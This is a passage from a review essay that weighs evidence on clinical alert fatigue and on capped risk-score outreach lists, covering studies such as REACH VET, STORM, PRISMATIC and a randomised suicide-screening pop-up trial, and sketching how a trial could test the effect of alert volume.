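An odds ratio of 0.38 would lower a physician's chance of responding from 50% to about 28%. Response was slightly higher in the group with the second-lowest alert volume than in the lowest, and dropped only above about 330 alerts in 90 days, or nearly four a day. Other alerts in the same visit lowered response only in the two middle groups. Physicians with the fewest recent alerts may have been able to attend to the extra ones, while those with the most may already have been ignoring the depression alert.

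The study by Murad and colleagues is stronger evidence for the fatigue view than the New York study. The results hardly changed when they compared each physician's responses with that physician's own at other times, so lasting differences between physicians cannot explain them. The alert itself also stayed the same, and the researchers adjusted for symptom severity, any existing depression diagnosis and any recent antidepressants.

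The effect of time is harder to rule out, because most physicians' alert counts were higher later in the study and the researchers adjusted for features of physicians and patients but not for the date. Physicians might have tired of the depression alert even without more alerts, although more than a year of steady response makes that less likely. Physicians who see more patients also get more alerts, so a high count may partly reflect a heavy workload.

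Another problem is that many of the alerts added in 2019 may have been poor, and physicians may have learned from them that the part of the screen where alerts appear was seldom worth checking. The information view would then explain a lower response even to a good alert. The researchers also measured response by clicks within alerts, so a physician who talked to the patient about depression without clicking on the alert would be counted the same as one who did nothing.

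### A hospital where doctors saw 1.3 alerts a day

*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no sign that physicians who saw more alerts overrode a larger share of them. Over four days in a large teaching hospital system, 461 physicians saw 2,455 drug interaction and allergy alerts and overrode 93% of them. The number of alerts a physician saw explained only 3% of the variation in override rates (R² = 0.03, p = 0.41), and the researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides.

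But physicians saw an average of only 1.3 of these alerts a day. At that rate, someone would see about 117 in 90 days, which would put them in UCLA's lowest group, where extra alerts made no clear difference either. If response starts to fall at four alerts a day, or at 40, a study in which most people see one or two will not detect it. The physicians presumably also saw other, uncounted kinds of alert. In a 2023 heart failure trial described in *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, hospital clinicians saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on days when they saw one of the trial's recruitment alerts.

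Each physician also saw only about five alerts over the four days, too few to measure individual override rates precisely. If every physician had the same 93% chance of overriding each alert, about 70% of those with five alerts would override all five, and most of the remaining variation would be luck. The reported R² of 0.03 and p-value of 0.41 are also hard to reconcile. With 461 physicians, that R² would give a p-value well below 0.001. The two figures would fit about 25 data points, which might mean that the researchers grouped physicians by the number of alerts they saw.

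The study is better evidence that low volume doesn't guarantee a high response. The hospitals had cut these alerts to about one a day, yet physicians still overrode nearly all of them. Doctors accepted 40% of the screened interaction alerts in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, compared with about 5% of interaction alerts here. The two places differed in many other ways, but a gap that wide is easier to explain by the alerts' content than by their number.

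Dexheimer, Kirkendall and colleagues (2017) studied much higher volumes in *The Effects of Medication Alerts on Prescriber Response in a Pediatric Hospital*, which covers 562,799 medication alerts over two years at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Prescribers were most likely to cancel or change an order on days when they saw 49 alerts. They did so for 38% of alerts on those days, while the usual rate was closer to 10%. The researchers had expected response to fall as daily volume rose.

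The estimate does not establish 49 alerts a day as the right number, because it is unadjusted and people who trigger that many are unusual. The researchers suggest that some may be specialists, such as cancer doctors, whose normal doses exceed the hospital's general limits. Cancelling one batch of orders could also count as a response to every alert in the batch. Response was lowest at about seven in the morning, near the start of ward rounds, when doctors write many orders at once and are short of time. A doctor's other work when an alert arrives may affect response more than the total number of alerts that day.

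### Trial-recruitment alerts and a misquoted rate of decline

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), which Ancker and colleagues cite, is the best-known evidence that response to alerts declines with exposure. Embi and Leonard followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks. An alert appeared when a patient might qualify for a clinical trial, and the researchers recorded whether the physician responded and whether the patient was referred.

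Embi and Leonard's abstract says that response fell by 2.7% "for each advancing time period" but doesn't give the length of a period. Ancker and colleagues restate this as 2.7% per week. Two news reports published when the study appeared, Health Data Management's *Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* and Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, give the period as two weeks. Two weeks fits the response rates better. Response started at about 50%, so a relative fall of 2.7% every week for 36 weeks would leave it at about 19%, while the same fall every two weeks would leave it at about 31%. Embi and Leonard reported a response of between 30% and 40% at the end. The decline was therefore about half as fast as Ancker and colleagues' figure implies.

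Even the slower decline is hard to attribute to volume. According to Fierce Healthcare, the study covered 907 alerts, or about five per physician in 36 weeks. One alert every seven weeks or so can hardly overload anyone by itself. The study randomised which physicians got alerts but not how many they got, so the decline is only a trend over time.

Referrals fell from about 33% of alerts to 9%, much faster than responses, according to Health Data Management. If physicians had just stopped noticing the alert, referrals and responses should have fallen at about the same rate. Many apparently kept answering it but referred fewer patients. They may have run out of suitable patients, which would have made the alert less useful, as the information view would predict, or they may have lost interest in the trial. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*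 (2016), an American government agency's summary of the study, nonetheless attributes the decline to increased exposure.

In the heart failure trial, eligible patients at first triggered a median of 12 such alerts each. The researchers then changed the rules, which halved that number. The 23 patients whom clinicians enrolled had triggered a median of two alerts before enrolment. Most of the later alerts were about patients who never enrolled.

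Long-term trends have the same weakness. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, studied 342,338 alerts at two Boston hospitals and found that the override rate rose between 2004 and 2013, reaching 90%. But 38% of the reactions behind the alerts were not true immune reactions, and some were side effects such as an upset stomach. Doctors may have overridden more alerts because they grew tired of them, or because they learned that many of the recorded allergies were not real allergies.

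### What happened when a hospital removed alerts

Removing some alerts and measuring the response to the rest is closer to what a workload cap does. On 22 January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, stopped showing warnings about drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those about severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before the change with the five months after it.

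The share of medication orders that triggered an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, while the share of those orders that staff erased in response rose from 5.3% to 7.4%. Although this response rate was 40% higher, staff erased fewer orders after an alert. The total number of medication orders was almost the same in both periods, so the number erased fell from roughly 3,300 to roughly 2,900.

Staff responses to the alerts that the hospital left unchanged indicate whether the change freed up attention. The researchers analyzed orders with only one alert separately, so that they could tell which alert staff were responding to.

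| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order (unchanged) | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy (unchanged) | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Drug interaction (only severe ones kept) | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The fatigue view predicts that response would rise in the first two rows. Response to duplicate alerts did not change, and the sample of about 42,000 alerts was large enough to rule out a relative rise of more than about 7%. Response to allergy alerts fell slightly.

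The acceptance rate rose only for interaction alerts, and this could have happened without any change in staff behaviour. Staff accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts (2.1%) before the change and 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) afterwards. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same rise. The software couldn't separate the two kinds in the earlier period, so the researchers couldn't check this, and they acknowledge that the rise might disappear in a comparison of severe warnings alone.

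The same arithmetic affects most reports of successful pruning. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. Suppose pharmacists accepted seven of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept seven of 50, an override rate of 86%, without paying any more attention. A machine-learning filter that hides the alerts doctors are likely to override will raise the response rate for the same reason. The filter usefully saves doctors from dismissing those alerts, but the higher rate is not evidence that they respond better to the rest.

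Counting responses per patient, rather than per alert, shows whether staff are acting less or just seeing more alerts. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* reports on an alert that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times after. Staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods, so the response rate per alert fell from about 60% to 14% only because the alert appeared more often.

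The Baltimore result is the most direct evidence against the fatigue view, but it comes from one hospital with unpromising alerts. Duplicate warnings appeared even for medicines that doctors routinely reorder several times a day, so staff had good reason to dismiss most of them whether or not they were tired. Every kind of alert appeared in the same font, colour and window. Some of the junior doctors also worked at another Johns Hopkins hospital, so their total exposure may have fallen by less than the figures indicate. Five months may also be too short to break the habit of dismissing alerts. The Baltimore researchers cite two earlier studies that cut alert volume and found no change in the share of alerts accepted.

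### A trial that holds precision fixed

A review by Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu (2026), *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, rates the evidence on alert fatigue as strong because observational studies and interviews agree. That rating is reasonable for the claim that clinicians dismiss most alerts and complain about their number. The records from New York and Los Angeles also show that clinicians who see more alerts respond to a smaller share of them. It is still unknown whether cutting the number of equally useful alerts would lead staff to act on more of those that remain. The UCLA results suggest that it might, at least for physicians who see several a day, and the Baltimore results suggest that it might not.

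Ancker and colleagues cite one randomised trial outside clinical software, which tested public health messages sent by email, fax or text. The odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% with each extra message per week. But remembering a message is different from acting on it, and the trial seems to have randomised how people got messages rather than how many they got.

To settle the question, a hospital would have to vary alert volume at random without changing precision. It could use the same cutoff for all doctors but show some of them every alert above it and others a random half. Precision would then be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. Reducing volume by raising the cutoff would usually raise precision too. The software should decide once per patient whether to hide alerts, because otherwise an alert hidden on Monday could reappear on Tuesday.

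The three views that concern staff behaviour predict different results for the doctors who see half as many alerts.

| View | Share of useful alerts acted on | Number of useful alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Rises | Falls by less than half, or even rises |
| Information | Stays the same | Falls by half |
| Staff time, if doctors had no time to spare | Rises, to as much as double | Stays about the same |

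Fatigue and lack of time could produce similar figures, so the trial should also record which alerts doctors open and how well they judge them. Only the fatigue explanation predicts that doctors with fewer alerts will judge the ones they open better.

Hospitals already have most of the tools to test this. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* describes a pilot trial of alerts about blood thinners in which the records software randomised 134 prescribers as they worked. The software didn't store a doctor's original order if the doctor changed it after an alert, so the researchers had to redesign the logging to measure the alerts' effect. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, a trial on kidney injury, the software logged alerts for patients in the control group without showing them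 to staff. Researchers could use the same method to check whether the hidden alerts were as precise as the visible ones.

The main outcome would be whether each response was right for the patient, as judged by reviewers who didn't know which group the doctor was in. If every doctor saw all the alerts for the first few months, the trial could also provide the measure Ray and colleagues recommend, a sustained change in appropriate responses from a baseline. The trial should randomise doctors or whole teams rather than patients, because a doctor who sees all the alerts for some patients and half for others gets a volume somewhere in between.

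It would need a lot of doctors. To detect a rise in response from 40% to 50% with the usual 80% power, researchers would need about 385 useful alerts in each group if every response were independent. But one doctor's responses resemble each other, and at UCLA the middle half of physicians ranged from 7% to 72%. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of useful alerts per doctor and ρ is the correlation between one doctor's responses. With 50 useful alerts per doctor and a correlation of 0.3, the multiplier is 15.7, and each group needs about 120 doctors. Baseline measurements would reduce that number. A system the size of UCLA's, with 418 physicians in its study, could run the trial by itself, but many single hospitals could not.

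The hardest problem is that half the doctors would miss alerts that might help their patients. An ethics committee would rightly refuse to let a trial hide warnings about dangerous drug combinations. It might accept the trial for reminders of uncertain benefit, or if a pharmacist or nurse reviewed every hidden alert and called the doctor about the urgent ones. Those calls would have to be rare, because they would interrupt doctors who are supposed to be interrupted less.

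## Do staff work through short lists?

Most of the evidence so far on how staff respond comes from alerts rather than outreach lists. Researchers have evaluated four large programmes, three American and one Welsh, that gave staff short lists based on risk scores. If capping a list is enough to get staff to act on it, they should have worked through most of the names.

### Up to six cancer patients a week

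Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want from treatment. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a way to prompt these discussions, called serious illness conversations, at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, 78 clinicians received a link to a list of up to six patients with appointments the following week. The software picked the patients at highest risk and left out anyone below 10%. Manz and colleagues give no reason for the six-patient limit.

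The list came with other prompts. A weekly email showed clinicians how many conversations they had held in the past four weeks and how they compared with their colleagues. On the morning of a listed patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or someone had held one with that patient in the previous two months. All the clinicians had already trained in these conversations.

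In the trial's stepped-wedge design, every site eventually starts the programme, but in random order, so researchers can compare sites that have started with sites still waiting. At the Pennsylvania clinics, clinicians recorded a conversation for 3.6% of high-risk encounters before the programme and 15.2% after it began.

The rate of recorded conversations quadrupled, but clinicians still recorded none for about 85% of encounters with high-risk patients. At that rate, a clinician with six names a week would hold about one conversation. The programme set a modest standard of eight conversations in four weeks, a third of the 24 names on four full lists, and worded its email according to whether the clinician had met it.

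The 85% figure somewhat overstates how many patients went without a conversation. The researchers counted a patient's first visit in each four-week period, so someone who came every month could appear several times but need only one conversation. Manz and colleagues also suggest that clinicians were short of time, that they recorded some conversations elsewhere, and that the model wrongly classed some patients as high-risk.

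In a follow-up, *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that 35% of high-risk patients had died by the end of the 40-week study. The model may have been wrong about some of the others, and a clinician might reasonably hesitate to discuss dying with someone who could live for years. But serious illness conversations are appropriate at any stage of cancer, so a patient who survives is not necessarily a false alarm. Of the patients who died, 44% were not in the high-risk group.

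The cap of six apparently excluded from the lists at least four in ten encounters above the 10% minimum. After the programme began, a quarter of all encounters were with patients whose predicted risk was at least 12%, but only 14% of encounters counted as high-risk.

Conversations with patients who were not on the lists also rose, from about 0.8% to 2.8% of encounters, and made up just over half of all conversations during the programme. Manz and colleagues suspect that clinicians had become used to thinking about the risk of death. The emails also counted conversations with any patient, so clinicians could improve their figures without using the lists.

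The trial tested all the parts together, so it cannot show what the cap contributed. Peer comparison probably wasn't the main cause. Clinicians had received weekly emails comparing them with colleagues for about a year before the trial, yet they still recorded conversations for only 3.6% of high-risk encounters.

A later trial at the same cancer centre supports this. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,450 patients with a predicted risk of at least 10%. All 163 clinicians got text reminders. The researchers randomly chose some clinical teams to receive peer comparisons as well, and some patients to receive a short pre-visit questionnaire about their wishes.

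| What the trial added to text reminders | Patients with a recorded conversation within six months |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.2% |
| Peer comparison | 11.5% |
| Patient questionnaire | 11.5% |
| Both | 14.1% |

Only the combination made a detectable difference, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.049). The two trials suggest that the list and the text messages accounted for most of the effect in 2019. Neither trial gave clinicians a list without reminders or compared a list of six with a list of 12, so the effect of the cap is still unknown.

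In the 40-week follow-up, clinicians recorded conversations for 13.5% of high-risk encounters, compared with 3.4% before the programme. The rate levelled off and did not fall, which is evidence that clinicians did not quickly become desensitised. The follow-up describes lists of six or more encounters, but the original paper describes lists of up to six, so the cap may have been looser in practice.

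The share of patients who received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. After adjustment, the odds were 75% lower, a much larger drop than in the raw figures. The size of the effect is uncertain because the comparison group included only 24 such patients. Manz and colleagues found no difference in hospice use, intensive care admissions near the end of life or deaths in hospital.

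### About 47 veterans a month at each facility

The veterans' suicide-prevention list described earlier is part of REACH VET, a programme run by the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA). In November 2016 VHA began sending each facility the names of the eight veterans with the highest risk scores. By February 2017 the list had grown to the top 0.1%, or about 6,600 veterans a month nationwide and about 47 at an average facility.

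The cutoff reflects risk more than staffing. McCarthy and colleagues note that veterans in the top 0.1% died by suicide at 30 times the overall rate, but they do not relate the cutoff to staff hours. VHA did limit the work for each veteran on the list. It recommended steps such as writing a safety plan, which sets out what a person will do in a crisis, but did not require them for everyone.

A coordinator at each facility receives the names and passes each one to the clinician who works most closely with that veteran. The clinician has to review the veteran's care and try to make contact within two weeks. McCarthy and colleagues report how often staff recorded these steps. The last row of the table combines their figures for attempted and successful contact.

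| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the name | 87% | 98% |
| Clinician acknowledged the name | 51% | 91% |
| Clinician reviewed the veteran's care | 46% | 88% |
| Clinician tried to make contact | 43% | 86% |
| Clinician made contact | 32% | 61% |

By October 2020, clinicians were trying to contact 98% of the veterans on the list. But VHA's target only required attempts, and about three in ten attempts had failed in the earlier period. A facility can therefore meet the target even if it fails to reach many of the veterans on its list.

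The list stayed about the same length while attempts rose from 43% to 98%, so the cap alone can't explain the increase. Over the same period, VHA sent monthly completion figures to regional leaders and gave extra help to facilities that lagged. National staff also regularly briefed senior officials and members of Congress. A short list may still have been necessary, since facilities might not have managed five times as many names even under that pressure.

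McCarthy and colleagues counted 40,816 veterans who entered the top 0.1% over 22 months, or about 13 a month at each facility, so roughly seven in ten veterans on a typical list of 47 had been on an earlier list. When a name came back, the clinician could decide whether further contact was needed, so the workload was probably lighter than the length of the list suggests. Completion kept rising for more than three years, whereas the fatigue view would predict that staff tire of such a repetitive list.

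Some facilities needed more than monthly figures. Landes (2024) evaluated 23 facilities that were below target and received facilitation, in which outside specialists helped local staff put the programme into practice. All four measures of completion improved over time, but only attempted contact improved by more than the general trend. The study compared the six months before facilitation with the six months after and had no comparison group. Facilities picked for poor results often improve anyway, so part of the gain may have happened without facilitation.

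High completion doesn't show that clinicians trusted the scores. Some hesitated to take part because nobody had shown that the programme worked, and completion rose while this was still unproven. They may have come to believe in the scores, or made the calls because VHA required them to.

McCarthy and colleagues tested whether veterans benefited by comparing those in the top 0.1% with those just below the cutoff. They measured how the gap between the two groups changed after veterans joined the list, then compared that change with the same calculation for 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. This helps separate the programme's effect from general trends and from the tendency of people at very high risk to improve over time.

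By the end of 2018, clinicians were completing the required care review for nearly nine in ten veterans on the list. New safety plans, which were recommended, remained much less common. Among veterans without a recent plan, 17% got one within six months, compared with 13% of similar veterans before the programme. Veterans on the list also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions than expected. The share with a documented suicide attempt was about five percentage points lower after adjustment.

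McCarthy and colleagues detected no effect on suicide. Of 30,288 veterans on the list with cause-of-death data, 84 died by suicide within six months, or about one in 360. They estimated that they would need more than 430,000 observations to detect a 10% reduction.

A longer evaluation didn't settle whether the programme reduces suicide. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) followed veterans for up to two years, with 266,246 observations. The estimated two-year suicide risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the result was compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 24% increase. The programme wasn't associated with deaths from other causes either. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients, so the programme could save some lives without a study of this size detecting the effect.

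### A mandatory review that grew from 1% to 5%

VHA has another list for patients who take prescribed opioids. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates each patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event in the next year. In March 2018, VHA began requiring facilities to review every patient in the top 1% of estimated risk, according to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*. Staff from several specialties had to go through each patient's risks and prescriptions, consider safer treatment, and record the review.

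Earlier opioid safety efforts covered everyone with certain risk factors, and limited clinician time made them less effective. A cutoff at the top 1% concentrated reviews on patients with a predicted risk above about 17%. VHA later widened the requirement to the top 5%, which lowered the cutoff to about 6%. It did so at randomly selected facilities in February 2019 and at the rest in August. This staggered rollout is the closest thing to an experiment on the length of an outreach list.

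The evaluation covered 44,042 patients who fell between the old cutoff and the new one. Within about four months of follow-up, staff reviewed 4.2% of these patients when the rule did not cover them and 29.8% when it did. The rule led to more reviews, but about 70% of the newly covered patients didn't get one. The longer list strained staff at many facilities, which then looked for quicker ways to do reviews. This fits the staff-time view.

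The larger workload's effect on deaths is harder to interpret. About 7% of patients died during follow-up in both groups, but after adjustment for trends over time and for differences between facilities and patients, the odds of death were 22% lower among those the wider rule covered. The researchers added deaths as an outcome after the trial began. They found no change in the original outcomes, which included overdoses, falls and suicide-related events, although closer attention may have led staff to record more of these.

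The reduction in deaths also looks too large to have come from the reviews alone. With a death rate of 6.7%, a 22% reduction in the odds prevents about 1.4 deaths per 100 patients. Under the wider rule, about 26 more patients in every 100 had reviews, and fewer than two of them would otherwise have died. To explain the whole reduction, the reviews would have had to prevent about four in five of those deaths. Doctors may also have changed prescriptions after seeing a patient labelled "very high risk", without a formal review, or the estimated reduction may be too high.

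The wider mandate may have harmed some patients. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 VHA patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder during the trial. The odds of death within 90 days were 74% higher at facilities under the wider mandate, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 6% to 187%. Among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not afterwards, the odds were nearly six times as high.

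One possible explanation is that reviews led doctors to stop opioids too abruptly. The sixfold figure is weak evidence for this, because patients who died soon after diagnosis had little time to get another prescription. The researchers also classified patients by facility, whether or not they were on the list, so the extra reviews could have taken staff time away from patients with a new diagnosis, though nobody has tested this.

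VHA also tested whether a warning would lead facilities to complete more reviews. It told a randomly chosen half of its 140 facilities that they would get additional oversight and support if they missed a target, which *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* gives as 97% of reviews. The rest got the same instructions without the warning. *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found that patients at the warned facilities were less likely to get a review. It found no detectable difference in adverse events or deaths.

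That result is some evidence against the view that supervision explains REACH VET's high completion. But a warning about future oversight is different from supervision that provides monthly figures and practical help. Staff may have taken the warning as a threat, or the difference between the two groups of facilities may be due to chance.

The trial of the wider rule excluded patients in the top 1%, the group that matters most for a workload cap, because they were on the list throughout. Its results show what happened to patients who joined the list, but not whether the longer list made staff less likely to review the patients at the top.

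### Welsh practices with a list but no extra staff

In the PRISMATIC trial in south Wales, general practices received risk scores without the extra community staff that planners had promised. Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018) report on 32 practices with 230,099 patients in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*. A tool called PRISM estimated each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. The trial introduced it to groups of practices in random order.

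PRISM sorted each practice's patients into four groups, with the 0.5% at highest risk in the top one. The Welsh health service separately paid practices to identify 0.5% of their patients for review and active management, or about 36 people at an average-sized practice in the trial. This target did not depend on how many staff a practice had.

Practices received two hours of training, a handbook, a helpline and advice from two local doctors. The training included suggestions for home visits, appointments arranged by the practice and case meetings, but the researchers left practices to decide how and when to use the scores. Planners had intended to give practices better access to community teams from several professions, but this didn't happen.

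On average, each practice logged in to PRISM about eight times during the trial. Logins understate its use, because most practices printed lists of patients, mainly for work linked to the payments. Snooks and colleagues do not report how many listed patients received a review or any other help, so the trial can't show whether staff worked through the lists.

Snooks and colleagues report that emergency admissions rose by 1%, emergency department visits by 3% and outpatient visits by 5% after PRISM was introduced. Costs rose by £76 per patient per year, although the tool cost 11 pence per patient in its first year. Deaths did not change detectably. The researchers suggest that the tool and the payments together made doctors more aware of unmet needs and more willing to send patients to hospital.

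But the costs don't fit this explanation well. Based on the researchers' estimates for each risk group, about 60% of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, and only about 6% came from the 0.5% at highest risk. Practices had little reason to put low-risk patients on a list. Some of the increase may reflect changes over time that the analysis did not fully remove, because every practice's period with PRISM came after its period without it.

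The result for the listed patients also depends on the method of analysis. On a logarithmic scale, which the researchers used to limit the influence of patients with very many admissions, emergency admissions rose most in the top 0.5%. On the ordinary scale, the adjusted figure for the same group fell slightly. The trial gives no good evidence that the list reduced admissions, but it is unclear whether the list increased them among the people on it.

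More staff might not have changed the outcome. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a review of 36 studies of case management, in which staff plan and coordinate care for vulnerable patients. The review found no significant effect on costs, deaths or use of health services. The much larger English scheme of 2% registers, budgeted at £480 million over three years, could have added evidence, but Snooks and colleagues note that its planned national evaluation never took place.

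### What came with each cap

The four programmes differ in almost everything except that they limited their lists.

| Programme | Limit on the list | Requirement and follow-up | Recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Up to six patients per clinician per week | Voluntary, with text reminders and peer comparison | Conversation at 15% of high-risk encounters |
| REACH VET | Top 0.1%, about 47 veterans per facility per month | Mandatory, with a coordinator and monthly figures | Attempted contact with 86% of veterans by late 2018 and 98% by late 2020 |
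| STORM after widening | Top 5% of patients prescribed opioids | Mandatory, with a warning of oversight at half of facilities | Review of 30% of newly covered patients |
| PRISMATIC | 0.5% of patients, about 36 per practice | Payment for identifying and managing patients, but no set way to use the scores | Not reported |

Clinicians in Pennsylvania had at most a handful of names a week, yet they didn't get most of the work done. REACH VET, which had a mandate, a named coordinator and regular feedback, had the highest completion rate. But STORM was also mandatory, and most of its newly covered patients went without a review. A mandate therefore doesn't guarantee completion when the list grows by more than staff can handle.

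The tasks also differed greatly. A REACH VET clinician could meet the contact target with an unanswered phone call, while an oncologist had to discuss death with a patient and document the conversation. A STORM review needed several professionals to consider the same case. The hours per case varied at least as much as the number of cases, so 47 names at one service could be less work than six at another.

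Precision does not explain the differences between programmes either. About one in 360 veterans on the REACH VET list died by suicide within six months, yet clinicians eventually tried to contact nearly all of them. More than a third of the high-risk patients in Pennsylvania died during the study, yet most encounters did not include a conversation. This suggests that requiring staff to act can produce a high response rate even when the event is rare. It doesn't refute the information view, because preventing a suicide is worth many phone calls.

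No programme seems to have varied the length of its list while keeping everything else the same. REACH VET came close when it switched from listing eight patients per facility to listing the top 0.1%, but the published completion figures begin after the change. STORM did vary its list length at random, and VHA could still use its records to see what happened to patients in the top 1% when their facility's list grew.

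As in the earlier example of 500 names, the effect of a longer list depends on whether staff start with the highest scores. A fall in reviews among the top 1% would mean that the longer list had crowded out the patients at highest risk, and that a cap could have protected them. If their reviews held steady, the extra names would not have harmed them, and VHA could have kept the longer list as long as staff started with the highest scores.

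## Who should receive the score, and should it interrupt them?

After deciding how many alerts to send, a hospital or county still has to choose who sees each one and how. A pop-up can interrupt a doctor during a visit, an icon can show the alert only when someone opens it, or a nurse elsewhere can read the alert before anyone on the ward hears about it.

### A pop-up and a passive display in the same clinics

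*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared a pop-up with a passive display at three neurology clinics in Tennessee. Neurologists there did not routinely ask every patient about suicide, although some conditions they treat, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medicines, past visits and demographics to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. Over six months it flagged 596 of 7,732 visits, all with an estimated risk of at least 2%.

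The records software then randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two displays. In 289 visits, a window opened on the clinician's screen with options for screening the patient. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window.

| | Pop-up | Passive display |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician decided to screen | 42% | 4% |
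| Notes contained a suicide risk assessment | 22% | 4% |

Pop-ups led to ten times as many decisions to screen, but about half of those decisions had no assessment recorded in the notes. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without writing down the answers, and others may have clicked an option just to close the window. The announcement from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which ran the trial, describes the 42% as assessments that doctors carried out, although only about half of them are documented.

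The passive display may not have helped at all. In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians had recorded an assessment for 8% of similar patients. The trial's figures may be too low, though, because they include only assessments that followed a click in the alert, and may leave out those by neurologists who asked about suicide without opening the window. Clinicians who sometimes got a pop-up may also have assumed that a patient without one was at low risk, as the students in the prescribing experiment seem to have done.

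### What the trial can't say about suicide attempts

Walsh and colleagues found no record of suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts, psychiatric admissions or related emergency visits in either group in the 30 days after the flagged visits. Their study therefore did not show that pop-ups prevent suicide attempts.

That is surprising, because the model's average estimate was about 3.3%, which implies roughly 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Vanderbilt University Medical Center also says that in earlier testing one in 23 flagged people later reported suicidal thoughts, a rate that would imply about 24 of these patients. The model may have overestimated risk in neurology clinics. Some patients may also have sought help elsewhere, which Vanderbilt's records would not show.

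A trial that could detect an effect on suicide attempts would have to be far larger. If 1% of flagged patients attempted suicide within 30 days and pop-ups halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 flagged visits in each group for the usual 80% power. These three clinics would take nearly eight years to supply them.

### Why one successful pop-up doesn't justify twenty

The case for interrupting clinicians is good when flags are as rare as they were in this trial. The 71 clinicians saw about four of the trial's pop-ups each in six months. Pop-ups produced about 18 more recorded assessments per 100 flagged visits than the passive display did, so each extra assessment took five or six interruptions.

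Those interruptions take little working time. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large academic health system where hospital staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or about five seconds on each. At that speed, a neurologist would spend half a minute handling pop-ups for each extra assessment. This excludes the time a doctor needs to get back to what she was doing and the time the assessment itself takes.

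If 20 teams each introduce a pop-up that appears in 8% of visits, a doctor with 15 visits a day will get an average of 1.6 pop-ups per visit, or 24 a day. At UCLA, response to a depression alert fell once physicians saw more than about four alerts a day. Each team could correctly find in a trial that its own pop-up works, and the combined number of pop-ups could still make every one of them less effective.

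Walsh and colleagues could not have detected this problem because their two groups faced the same background of other alerts, and the researchers did not measure whether the suicide pop-up changed how clinicians responded to those alerts. In its announcement, Vanderbilt left alert fatigue to future studies. One such study could randomly vary how many systems may interrupt each clinician and record the response to every alert, old and new. Until then, a hospital that limits the number of alerts could make teams compete for permission to interrupt clinicians.

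### Nurses who read the alerts first

*What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, changed who received its risk scores. Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor recalculates every hour the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die there or need an unplanned move to intensive care. During a pilot in two Californian hospitals, clinicians could see the scores on their dashboards. When Kaiser extended the monitor to 19 more hospitals, it removed the displays and sent the alerts to specially trained nurses working remotely.

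An alert goes out when a patient's risk of deteriorating over the next 12 hours reaches 8%. According to Escobar (2020), this cutoff produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients and has a sensitivity of 49%, so it misses about half of the patients who deteriorate. A remote nurse reads the patient's chart and calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who responds to deteriorating patients. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and contacts the doctor, who can start emergency treatment, ask for palliative care, or both. The remote nurse then follows the chart to check that staff have done what the programme requires.

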